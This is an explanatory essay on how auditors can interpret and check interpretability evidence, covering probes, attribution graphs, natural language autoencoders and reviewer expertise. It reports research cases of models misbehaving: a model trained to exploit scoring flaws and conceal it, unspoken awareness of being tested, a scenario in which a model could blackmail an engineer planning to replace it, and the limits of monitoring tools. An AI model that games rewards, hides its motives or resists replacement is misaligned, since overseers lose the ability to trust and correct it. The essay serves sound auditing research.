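In its 2025 article *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic described its attribution graph method as a kind of microscope, said that neuroscience had inspired the work, and referred to linked features as circuits. Each of these comparisons fits some findings and misrepresents others.

| Analogy | What carries over | What does not | Wrong inference a reader may draw |
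|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity | Many units are active at once, and changing some of them can change behaviour | Researchers can read every activation exactly and rerun the same prompt | The model has a deception centre, and it "lights up" only when the model deceives |
| Thoughts | A model can hold information that affects its answer but never appears in it | A feature's label is someone's summary of examples, and a model may be unable to report what it computed | The model knew what it was doing and could have told us |
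| Circuits | Information passes from part to part, and interrupting it can change the output | Nobody designed the parts, one part may do several jobs, and routes vary between prompts | Removing one component removes the behaviour |
| A microscope | The method shows detail that nobody could see from behaviour alone | A sparse autoencoder is itself a trained model, and it leaves an error term | Everything in the picture is simply there, and blank areas are empty |

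In 2006, Russell Poldrack warned neuroscientists against their own version of the first mistake, which is to infer what a person is thinking from activity in a brain region. The same region may be active during many kinds of task. Anthropic met the same problem when features flagged transcripts in which the model was only reading about a concept. A presenter who compares features with brain regions could mention Poldrack's warning, since it is one of the parts of the analogy that applies best to models.

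Pictures of brains may also make readers overestimate how well they understand a text. Wiley and colleagues describe an experiment by Ikeda and colleagues in which undergraduates read about brain activity in depression. Those who also saw brain scans rated their comprehension higher than those who read the text alone, but did no better on a test. A heat map of activations drawn to look like a scan might have the same effect on officials, though nobody seems to have tested this.

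The circuit analogy is most misleading when a reviewer is judging a safeguard. If an electrician cuts the only wire to a lamp, the lamp will stay off. A reviewer who pictures the model this way might think the flattery in the invented experiment survived because the suppression was done carelessly, when the model may have another way to produce it.

### The dispute over mental language

"Thoughts" is the most contested of the four analogies, partly because some researchers think a model may literally have something like beliefs or goals. Others think such words mislead even as shorthand.

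Drew McDermott raised this objection in 1976, when he complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and then credited the programs with understanding. He suggested renaming the part "G0034" to see whether anyone still found the claim convincing. Similarly, a presenter could show a colleague the passages and intervention results for a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" but withhold the label. Murray Shanahan argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that words like "knows" and "believes" get their meaning from human life. People who apply them freely to a system that predicts words may expect it to have other human abilities.

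The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of mental language, arguing that it is reasonable to describe a system as having beliefs and goals when this helps to predict what it will do. If a programmer says that a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early, an opponent learns something useful that would be hard to extract from the code. Technical wording also has dangers, because an official who reads that "direction 4,117 had a high mean projection" is unlikely to realise that the model may behave differently when researchers are testing it. Many of the questions reviewers must answer, such as whether a model is hiding its goals, are already in mental terms.

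The chess program in Dennett's example doesn't have to represent the rule "get the queen out early" anywhere, because the tendency may result from many other rules. Saying that the program believes it should get its queen out early describes how it plays and doesn't identify any part of it. A presenter who writes that certain activations show the model "believed it was being tested" goes further and claims that those activations are the belief, which an accurate probe doesn't establish on its own.

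In 2024, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed conditions for treating a representation inside a model as a belief. The representation should be accurate, fit with the model's other representations, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does. Few write-ups could show all of this. Presenters can still use a mental word if they define it by the evidence, as in "We say the model 'suspected a test' when the probe's score was above the threshold." A plain alternative is safer when it is just as short. For example, "the model had information about Texas" commits the presenter to less than "the model thought of Texas".

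The word "thoughts" can also lead reviewers to expect that a model can explain itself. In an example from the 2025 Anthropic article, Claude added 36 and 59 along two parallel routes, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, may strengthen this expectation because their output can read like the model's own account of itself.

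### An analogy for the flattery probe

For an official who has never met a probe, the presenter of the invented flattery finding might write:

> The probe works a little like a smoke alarm. An alarm reacts to smoke, which burnt toast also produces. The probe reacts to a pattern in the activations that may also occur when praise is deserved. Of its 670 flags, 180 were right. The comparison does not apply to our suppression experiment. Clearing the smoke from a room does not put out the fire, but suppressing the probe's direction reduced the number of flattering answers on 100 prompts from 40 to 22.

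The correspondences are as follows:

| Smoke alarm | Flattery probe |
|---|---|
| Fire | Flattery |
| Smoke | The pattern in the activations that the probe reads |
| The alarm sounds | The probe flags a conversation |
| Burnt toast | Possibly deserved praise, which the presenter has not tested |
| A fire with too little smoke to set off the alarm | The 20 flattering conversations that the probe missed |
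| Someone goes to look | A person reads the flagged conversation |

Up to this point, the relations match and help the official see why a flag isn't proof. The second experiment doesn't fit the analogy. Smoke is a by-product of fire, so a reader relying on the comparison would conclude that the pattern has no effect on what the model writes. The experiment suggests that it does, so the analogy fails Gentner's test of not contradicting what is already known. The presenter should drop the analogy there and describe the result directly, without looking for a second one.

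Comparing the probe to a kitchen alarm could also lead people to take its flags less seriously. Someone whose kitchen alarm goes off every week may be used to ignoring it, but a reviewer who ignored the probe's flags would miss 180 flattering conversations. The actual counts therefore have to stay in the same paragraph as the comparison.

An interpretability researcher doesn't need the smoke alarm analogy and may find it patronising. In an interactive report, the presenter could put it behind a link, since people in the skin-cancer task liked analogies better when they had asked for them. Even officials should set the analogy aside when deciding how many flagged conversations to read, because they need the error rates and the base rate for that. To check whether a reader has taken the analogy too far, the presenter can ask what would happen to the model's answers if researchers suppressed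 the pattern. Someone who answers "nothing" is still treating the pattern like an alarm, which can be silenced without affecting the fire.

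## Plain-language descriptions of activations, and how reviewers can check them

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a paragraph of English that reads just as smoothly when it is wrong. The presenter who compared the flattery probe to a smoke alarm knew what the experiments had found and could drop the comparison where it stopped fitting, but nobody with that knowledge corrects an NLA's paragraph as it is generated.

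### How an NLA learns to describe an activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). It uses three copies of one language model. The target is the model under study, and it stays fixed. The verbaliser receives one of the target's activations in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five snippets of text about it. The reconstructor receives only those snippets and produces a list of numbers as an estimate of the original activation.

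If *h* is the activation and *ĥ* is the guess, the error is ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. Training repeats these steps over a large body of text:

1. The target reads a passage, and the software copies its activation at one position.
2. The verbaliser writes a description of that activation.
3. The reconstructor turns the description into a guess, and the software computes the error.
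4. Training adjusts the reconstructor so that its guesses come closer to the original.
5. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that led to small errors.

These steps don't require the descriptions to be in readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the error fell. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, then trained the verbaliser and the reconstructor on those guesses. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the style it learned from them. The descriptions sound like thoughts partly because the verbaliser was trained on Claude's guesses about thoughts.

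The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the NLA's average error to the error from always guessing the average activation. NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their reconstructions left out 20–40% of the variation between activations. Each NLA also describes activations from only one layer.

### Why a good reconstruction can rest on false sentences

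A false description can still contain enough information for the reconstructor to identify the activation. Similarly, someone looking for a photograph of "the red car outside the bakery" may pick out the right one even if the shop is a butcher's. Šekrst and Geld (2026) base their criticism on this point in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A low reconstruction error shows that a description is sufficient to identify an activation, but not whether the description is true.

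In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much individual claims affect the reconstruction score by taking a published NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B and replacing one specific claim at a time with a false alternative. The unaltered descriptions scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims made a detectable difference. The true share is probably higher, because in a related control the method recovered a topic known to be in the activation just 28% of the time. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends mostly on the gist of a description.

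A second test supports the same conclusion. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used an NLA's own reconstructor to judge descriptions. The reconstructor ranked the right description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It did so only 60.2% of the time when the alternative differed from the right description by one false claim. That result could be due to chance, since it comes from 35 comparisons and has a standard error of 6.7 points. Denamganaï also had to treat the NLA's own descriptions as true, so some of the "right" ones may have contained errors.

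The statements a natural language autoencoder (NLA) starts from can strongly affect how plausible its later statements are. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) started one NLA on entirely implausible statements instead of Claude's sensible ones. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as the other NLAs, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. They used a small model, and the result may not hold for larger ones. Still, it means that a high reconstruction score gives reviewers almost no evidence that an NLA's statements are true.

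### What Anthropic found with NLAs

NLAs have nevertheless helped in real audits. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. They also did so before the user mentioned vodka, the first plausible cue for Russian. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data.

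In another case, the model had to report a tool's answer to a calculation, and the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this account of the earlier calculation. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the position where the model wrote the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read this as the model registering the mismatch, not as a plan to deceive.

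The most widely quoted results concern models' unspoken awareness of being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of such awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, where the model never wrote that it suspected anything. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random positions in each transcript and counted the transcript if a grading model flagged any of them. Using a different number of positions would have given different percentages, so the figures are useful for comparing tests but don't measure how often the model believed it was being tested.

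The measure also moved in the expected direction in two further experiments. It rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness and fell when they steered it away, and it tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that the descriptions track some difference between tests and real use. But they point out that the model might be representing the artificial style of the prompt, or the format of a benchmark, without believing that it is being tested, and all three comparisons would look the same in that case.

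Anthropic also tried NLAs in an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent had to discover the motive behind dozens of such habits. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12–15% of runs, while agents without one succeeded in under 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools. The NLA helped agents connect the habits to a common cause but didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. It didn't help agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, because they often found the documents describing the flaws almost immediately.

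### How often the descriptions are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rate of false claims "substantial" and found that it stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the theme of a passage were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For instance, the NLA named a real chronicle when describing a text on Korean historical records that didn't mention it. Most false claims were related to the passage in this way, which makes them harder to spot.

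In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and found that the preceding text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the assertions. One passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. A description from the Qwen NLA correctly identified that the passage was about a real name, but offered three invented ones.

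The count may be somewhat too strict, because a description could be correct about what the model was about to write but lack support in the text so far. A language model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the passage from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The descriptions are therefore informative, but a reviewer still can't quote a sentence from one as a finding.

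Researchers have begun to reduce the errors. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs by the original method, unsupported claims became more common, and changing the reconstruction task slowed that growth. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training stage in which a language model rewarded claims it could verify against the text and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, but when they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The reward acts only on claims that can be checked against the text, so claims about the model's reasoning could be as wrong as before. If the checkable claims become reliable, reviewers may trust the claims about reasoning too.

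### How automatic feature labels compare

A language model often writes the labels on sparse autoencoder features too, based on the passages that activated each feature most. To score a label, another model uses it to predict where the feature will be active in other text, and the software compares the predictions with the real activity. As Šekrst and Geld note, this test doesn't distinguish a label that describes what the feature responds to from one that describes something merely correlated with it. A label can therefore score well but fail on a different kind of text.

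A sparse autoencoder label such as "undeserved praise" stays the same from one conversation to the next, so researchers can look for counterexamples and correct it. An NLA writes a new description for every activation, so finding an error in one description does little to help researchers judge the next. A sparse autoencoder also applies a simple calculation to the activation, which leaves little room for invention. An NLA's verbaliser is a full language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it could draw its own inferences and describe something the activation doesn't contain.

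However, the fixed dictionary limits what feature labels can describe. In the auditing game, the labels revealed individual habits, such as the one involving chocolate, but never the idea of exploiting the scoring system, probably because the dictionary had no clear feature for it. The NLA could describe that idea.

### Why a paragraph needs more checking than a graph

In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it. In one run where the model did not blackmail the engineer, an NLA description included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." A separate model, trained to write in the style of Claude's guesses about thoughts, produced that sentence from a list of numbers. An official could easily mistake it for a confession written by the model under test.

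An official who can't read an attribution graph will probably ask for help, but nothing about a fluent paragraph prompts them to do so. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has heard that NLAs reveal a model's thoughts will treat a description as testimony, and the absence of a worrying description as proof of innocence. Nobody seems to have tested how much reviewers trust each format, but treating that absence as proof would be a serious mistake. In the blackmail test, the NLA measure found awareness less often than the model expressed it in its own writing, apparently because 50 positions were too few to cover an answer thousands of tokens long.

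A description can mix claims that need different evidence. Take "The user is a nervous student, and the assistant wants to please her." A reviewer can check the claim about the user by reading the conversation, but can't check the claim about the model's motive that way. Both claims are phrased as the same kind of fact, so the presenter has to separate them.

### Four checks on a description

The easiest check is **recurrence**, which means looking for claims that appear in several descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared descriptions at the last ten positions of a passage and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true. A presenter can also sample several descriptions of one activation, because the verbaliser gives a different one each time. Looking for repeated claims filters out random inventions, but a verbaliser that tends to mention deception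 will mention it repeatedly.

**Control activations** can expose such habits. The presenter runs the NLA on conversations where the claim should be false and counts how often it still appears. These conversations have to closely match the original. Lek and colleagues, for example, pair sentences such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". If a reader can't tell from the descriptions who lent the book, the descriptions convey only the topic.

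A second method for checking a description should be able to give a different result from the first. Another sample from the same verbaliser is hardly an independent check, and neither is a good score from its own reconstructor, since the two were trained together. In small artificial models, Dingeto found that such pairs developed private codes, in which the reconstructor had learned to rely on false wording. Most of that reliance disappeared when an independently trained reconstructor was given the same text. Anthropic's NLAs show little sign of such codes, because paraphrasing their descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction.

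A probe is a more independent check on a description because it reads the activation directly. Dingeto trained a small language model so that chosen content stayed easy for probes to read. A new probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. When he edited descriptions to make them false while keeping a good reconstruction score, the probe still ranked claims correctly 95% of the time. But this check only covers content the developer chose in advance.

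**Changing the described content** is the most demanding check. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description so that it was about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference between the two results, Δ. They then added this to the model's activation:

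*h* → *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Here *α* sets the strength of the change. If the description was irrelevant to the rhyme, the model should still have written "rabbit". When the change was strong enough, it stopped writing "rabbit", and about half the time it rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead.

A second experiment is more persuasive than adding a mouse direction, which might simply make a model more likely to write "mouse". A user asked for an odd number, but hidden instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation and applied the resulting difference to the model. It then gave odd numbers more often, and a random direction had less effect. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows the activation affects the choice, but not that it is a belief, since editing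 a representation of the instructions would have the same effect. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

Suppose the presenter of the invented flattery finding has run an NLA on the reply that called a student's essay "wonderful". After these checks, the write-up might read:

> One description at the word "wonderful" included "eager to please an anxious student". Nothing in the conversation suggests anxiety, so we disregard that detail. We then read descriptions at ten positions in each of 40 other replies, 20 flattering and 20 whose praise was deserved. Eagerness to please appeared at three or more positions in 15 of the flattering replies, but also in 12 of the others, so we do not treat it as evidence of flattery. We have not tested whether altering this content changes the replies.

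The first description alone would have made a better story. The control replies show that it probably reflects warm praise of any kind.

### Scoring explanations by counterfactual experiments

These checks test whether a description is true. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues asked whether a description helps anyone predict what the model will do. A reader should be able to use a good explanation of a behaviour to work out which changes to the prompt would stop that behaviour.

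One automated system collects odd behaviour from ordinary use and looks for its causes by editing prompts. In one case, the open model Gemma misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 answers. When the system renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the error.

For each experiment, a second AI model predicted whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. An edit counted as having an effect if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved by 15 or less. The second model had access to the conversation and, in some conditions, to NLA descriptions, labelled sparse autoencoder features or an activation oracle. The table gives the chance that it ranked an edit with an effect above one without, so random guessing would score 0.5.

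| Predicting model | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With feature labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The descriptions changed predictions, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. In one case where the descriptions hurt, Gemma had called a tool with the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA descriptions mentioned famous streamers, of whom xQc is one. The predicting model concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer.

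Karvonen and colleagues attribute the failure to descriptions that leave out causes. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but among 479 edits that had an effect, there were only 3 for which any of the descriptions consulted stated that one led to the other. This may also explain why NLAs did better in the auditing game. A motive that researchers implanted shows up as a strange idea with no source in the conversation, whereas the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually a part of the prompt that the reader can already see.

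The study is not evidence against patching or steering, because the predicting models couldn't intervene on the target. It also tested only behaviours whose cause a prompt edit could isolate, while auditors need interpretability most where no such edit exists. Finally, the readers were capable AI models, and weaker readers may have more to gain. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B could judge a writer's native language better from NLA descriptions than from the writer's essay, but that Claude Opus 4.8, given only the essay, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either.

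Supporters of NLAs often recommend them for generating hypotheses, which other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that auditors need help generating hypotheses. They described four behaviours from the original NLA paper to older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked for five guesses at each cause. For each behaviour, the cause indicated by the NLA was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. But if plausible hypotheses are easy to generate, a reviewer should give more weight to the experiment that supported one over the others.

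### Explanations that let readers verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) similarly argue in *In Search of Verifiability*, based on research on people who make decisions with AI advice, that an explanation improves decisions mainly when it lets the person verify the advice. In their example, an AI system reports that a maze has a route to the exit. A person can only trust the report or solve the maze. If the system also draws the route, the person can trace it in seconds and reject it if it crosses a wall.

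Researchers reviewed 29 comparisons of people and AI working together with each working alone. The combination did better than either alone in all five comparisons where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In 21 of the other 24 it didn't, and in the remaining three it did, but it performed equally well without the explanations. Most of the unsuccessful explanations showed which words or facts had influenced the AI, which doesn't establish whether its answer is right.

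The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification. They counted written reasons as verifiable for quiz questions and unverifiable for logic problems, and someone else might have classified them differently. An explanation can also help without proving the answer right or wrong. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld accept that this happens, but think such obvious errors are rare.

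Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions and exclude audits, which is a more serious difficulty for auditors. A reviewer can check a route through a maze directly, so it doesn't matter whether the system found it in the way it describes. But a reviewer who wants to know whether a model is hiding a goal has to judge how the model reached its answer. Some questions, such as whether a model will behave well next year, have no answer to verify yet. Verification can also work in only one direction. A route that hits a wall doesn't show that the maze has no exit, and an NLA description that doesn't mention deception doesn't show that there was none.

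Even so, presenters can use the argument as a practical test by asking whether the page contains something the reviewer can trace. An NLA description alone is like being told that a route exists. The edited description and the change in the model's rhyme are closer to a drawn route, at least for a reviewer who can rerun the experiment. Fok and Weld also suggest that people deciding which of three exits is nearest need to see the shortest route to each. Likewise, a presenter who favours one explanation of a behaviour should show the evidence for and against the alternatives.

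### AI assistants that investigate and report

Some researchers want AI systems to do much of the presenter's work. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), Jacob Steinhardt, co-founder of the research organisation Transluce, proposes training specialised assistants on tasks that require knowledge of a model's internals, such as predicting what an intervention will do. The assistants would then answer questions and make claims that people can test. In his group's Predictive Concept Decoders, one part of the assistant compresses an activation into a short list of concepts and another part answers questions from that list alone, so a person can see the concepts each answer is based on.

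Early versions of such assistants already exist. The agents in Anthropic's auditing game questioned the target, chose which activations to read and submitted a written report. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that investigates a behaviour for one or two dollars. They describe its explanations as often compelling but think many are partly wrong. They therefore used only the measured outcomes of its experiments as evidence, and reviewers could do the same.

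Steinhardt suggests training assistants to be helpful by rewarding them for how well people perform after reading their answers, with another language model standing in for the people. The risk is that an assistant learns to say whatever persuades the stand-in. Karvonen and colleagues found a related problem when they trained models to explain their own behaviour in words. The explanations helped weaker AI readers predict what the model would do. But they misled stronger readers with confident, specific claims that were often wrong, a difference that a test on only one kind of reader would have missed.

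The assistant may also share the weaknesses of the system it investigates. In Anthropic's game, the target, the NLA, the investigating agent and the grader were all Claude models. Two authors graded 22 reports by hand to calibrate the grader, which guards against some errors. But if all these models are biased toward the same false explanation, their agreement is weak evidence. An assistant from another developer would share fewer of these weaknesses, though Gemini's results with NLA descriptions show that an outside model can make different mistakes when interpreting the evidence.

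A reviewer can repeat parts of an investigation, though not all of it. Suppose an assistant's report makes 50 claims, each with an experiment attached, and five of the claims are wrong. A reviewer who reruns ten experiments chosen at random has about a 69% chance of rerunning at least one that belongs to a wrong claim. The reviewer has to choose the ten, because the assistant could pick only experiments that work.

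Rerunning experiments can't show what an assistant left out. To estimate how much it misses, someone has to test it on a model whose faults are already known. Researchers do this with AuditBench, a set of models with hidden behaviours. Anthropic's game was also a test of this kind, and even the agents with an NLA missed the hidden motive in at least 85% of their runs when they didn't have the training data.

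## Whether these aids work for expert reviewers

In an audit, the person judging what an AI assistant or a human presenter reports is usually a professional. Most experiments on segmentation, signalling and analogies, however, tested students who were new to the material. The results may not carry over to professionals, because help designed for beginners can hold back people who already know the subject, an effect called expertise reversal.

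### Why help can get in the way

Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, traces the effect to working memory. Readers of difficult material need either knowledge in long-term memory or guidance on the page to direct their attention and next steps. A novice without guidance lacks both and has to search by trial and error, while an expert given detailed guidance has to match it against what they already know. Both tasks use up working memory that the reader needs for the material itself.

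In the attribution graph for the Dallas prompt, the arrow from "Texas" to "Austin" stands for influence. An official who has never seen an attribution graph needs a sentence explaining this, and the explanation reduces their extraneous load. An interpretability researcher doesn't need the sentence but will probably read it anyway, and may wonder whether it means something more than the obvious. One such sentence adds very little extraneous load for the researcher, but 20 of them around a graph could make the path harder to follow.

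A 2025 meta-analysis of expertise reversal by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues covered 60 studies, 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants. According to *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a Learning and the Brain article for teachers, students with little prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support (*d* = 0.505), while students with a lot of prior knowledge learned less (*d* = −0.428). The average low-knowledge student with high support would outscore about 69% of similar students with low support, compared with about 33% for the average knowledgeable student. The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

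On a panel with equal numbers of both kinds of reader, these two effects would nearly cancel out, averaging about 0.04. A presenter who tried a heavily explained report on such a panel and looked only at the average would conclude that the explanations made no difference, even though they helped half the readers and hindered the other half.

It is less clear that a reviewer who learns less from a page also judges it less well. Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes an experiment by Oksa and colleagues in which people read extracts from Shakespeare's plays. Some had only the original text, while others also had a line-by-line modern translation with explanatory notes. Novices learned better with the notes, but Shakespeare experts did better without them. The experts who had notes reported a higher mental load, because they couldn't help checking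 the notes against their own interpretations.

Stopping to check an explanation can distract a learner, but it is most of an auditor's job. A reviewer who checks whether the evidence justifies each feature label will read more slowly and may remember less, but may also catch an error they would have missed in an easier read. Experiments on expertise reversal usually measure what people learned, so this reviewer would score worse in them. These experiments are fairly good evidence that explaining the basics takes up experts' attention, but much weaker evidence that it leads them to worse verdicts.

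A presenter can still avoid some of this drawback by separating explanations of the method from their own interpretation of the result. Specialists already know things like what a probe is and should be able to skip those explanations, but they need to read and challenge the interpretation. If a paragraph mixes the two, they have to read through the explanation to find the interpretation.

Kalyuga adds that the reversal is often incomplete. Some techniques that help novices do not harm more knowledgeable learners when the gap in knowledge is modest. Even when the reversal is complete, experts usually still do better than novices. A report with too much explanation may therefore slow a specialist down without making them a worse reviewer than an official.

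### Whether all three aids reverse

Segmentation may be an exception. *A meta-analysis of the segmenting effect* (Rey, Beege and colleagues, 2019) found that learners with high prior knowledge gained more from it than learners with little or none, the opposite of what expertise reversal predicts. The difference was in retention. Reviewers need to remember what they read, but it is more important that they can apply it to questions the page doesn't answer.

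One possible reason is that dividing material adds no words, so an expert has nothing redundant to reconcile. Experts may also make better use of a pause because they have more knowledge to connect the new material to. Neither explanation has much direct support, and at least one experiment points the other way. In 2011, Spanjers and colleagues compared segmented and continuous animations of worked examples. Segmentation made learning more efficient for students with less prior knowledge but not for those with more, although the difference was in effort, not test performance. These results suggest that dividing a dense page probably won't harm a specialist, but they don't establish that it will help.

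Signals appear to help less as readers know more, but not to become harmful, which is the pattern Alpizar and colleagues found in their meta-analysis. Analogies are riskier because they add content that specialists have to compare with a better account they already have. In Donnelly and McDaniel's work, an analogy lowered the scores of some students, who had met the concepts before. Mayer also accepts that some of his design principles help more when learners have little knowledge.

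*A meta-analysis of Richard Mayer's multimedia learning research* pooled 591 effects from 181 studies in 92 articles, all with Mayer as an author. The overall effect was *g* = 0.37 (*g* is *d* corrected for small samples). It varied with the learners' age, among other things, and declined slightly with each year of publication. Hendrick reports in *Which Multimedia Strategies Actually Improve Learning?*, a commentary on the paper, that university students and medical trainees benefited most, while elementary and graduate students showed smaller or non-significant effects. He suggests that these multimedia designs may work best for people who have some background but aren't yet experts.

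Level of education is a poor measure of topic knowledge, so this result may be less discouraging for presenters than it seems, even though most reviewers have at least one degree. A doctoral student in history may know nothing about how lightning forms. Medical trainees, many of whom are graduates, were among those who gained most. The effect may also have been non-significant only because few studies tested that group.

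### Who counts as an expert

In experiments on expertise reversal, "expert" means someone fluent in a narrow kind of task, a definition most auditors would not expect. Kalyuga points out that by this definition even preschool children can be experts at some paper-folding tasks. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) describes an experiment in which 93 students were randomly assigned to read one of two introductions to statistical data analysis. Those who got the version with extra examples and illustrations counted as "experts". That difference in preparation was enough to produce a reversal on the transfer test, but not on the retention test.

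Most reviewers will be experts on some parts of a report and novices on others. A safety engineer with 20 years in aviation is a novice at reading sparse autoencoder features, so the evidence on students may apply to them quite well. An official who has just read two good pages about probes may already find another explanation of them tiresome.

| Reviewer | Probably knows | May need explained |
|---|---|---|
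| Interpretability researcher at another organisation | What an autoencoder's error term leaves out | How many false alarms a monitoring team can handle |
| Risk specialist from another industry | Base rates, and failures with a common cause | What an activation is, and why suppressing one direction may leave other routes |
| Outside evaluator of AI models | How models behave when they suspect a test | How this developer chose its features and thresholds |

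A single setting for "expert" or "beginner" would suit none of them. For the invented flattery probe, the presenter could instead attach optional help to each difficulty:

> The probe flagged 670 of 10,000 conversations, and 180 of those flags were right.
> *What is a probe?* | *Why are most of the flags wrong?*

The risk specialist might open the first link and the researcher the second. In a series of similar reports, the presenter could also drop explanations as reviewers get used to them. Kalyuga describes a study by Nückles and colleagues in which psychology students wrote learning journals with prompts. Students whose prompts gradually disappeared as they improved did better than students who kept them throughout.

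Optional help depends on readers knowing what they don't understand, which is risky to assume even of specialists. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) reports interviews with 18 machine learning practitioners who worked with text data at a large technology company, followed by trials of early design ideas with seven practitioners. The researchers call self-described experts "perpetual intermediates" who could benefit from regular teaching about interpretability methods, regardless of their experience. Seven people are too few to show how common this is, but it is plausible in a field where someone who learned to read attribution graphs in 2025 had to learn about natural language autoencoders in 2026.

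Asking reviewers how much they know may not help either. For *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) tried to recruit data scientists through online forums and LinkedIn. Almost everyone rated their own AI literacy highly, and 400 responses also scored highly on an objective test. But in interviews, most of these respondents turned out to know much less than their scores suggested, and they were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded that round and recruited again through university newsletters, professional groups and people they trusted.

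### Data scientists and charts they could not explain

Data scientists resemble interpretability reviewers more than students do, because they judge models for a living, often with charts. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists used two popular tools. One was SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs, so that a chart might show how much someone's age raised their predicted income. The other builds generalised additive models, which are simple enough that software can plot each input's contribution separately.

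Researchers first watched 11 data scientists use one of the tools on 1994 US census data, with a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They had planted six problems in the data. For instance, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, as if someone had filled in missing values carelessly. This produced a conspicuous spike in the chart at 38, but only four of the 11 noticed the problem. One participant saw that 38 had the strongest positive influence on income, was "not sure why", and concluded that it made sense. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems and rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

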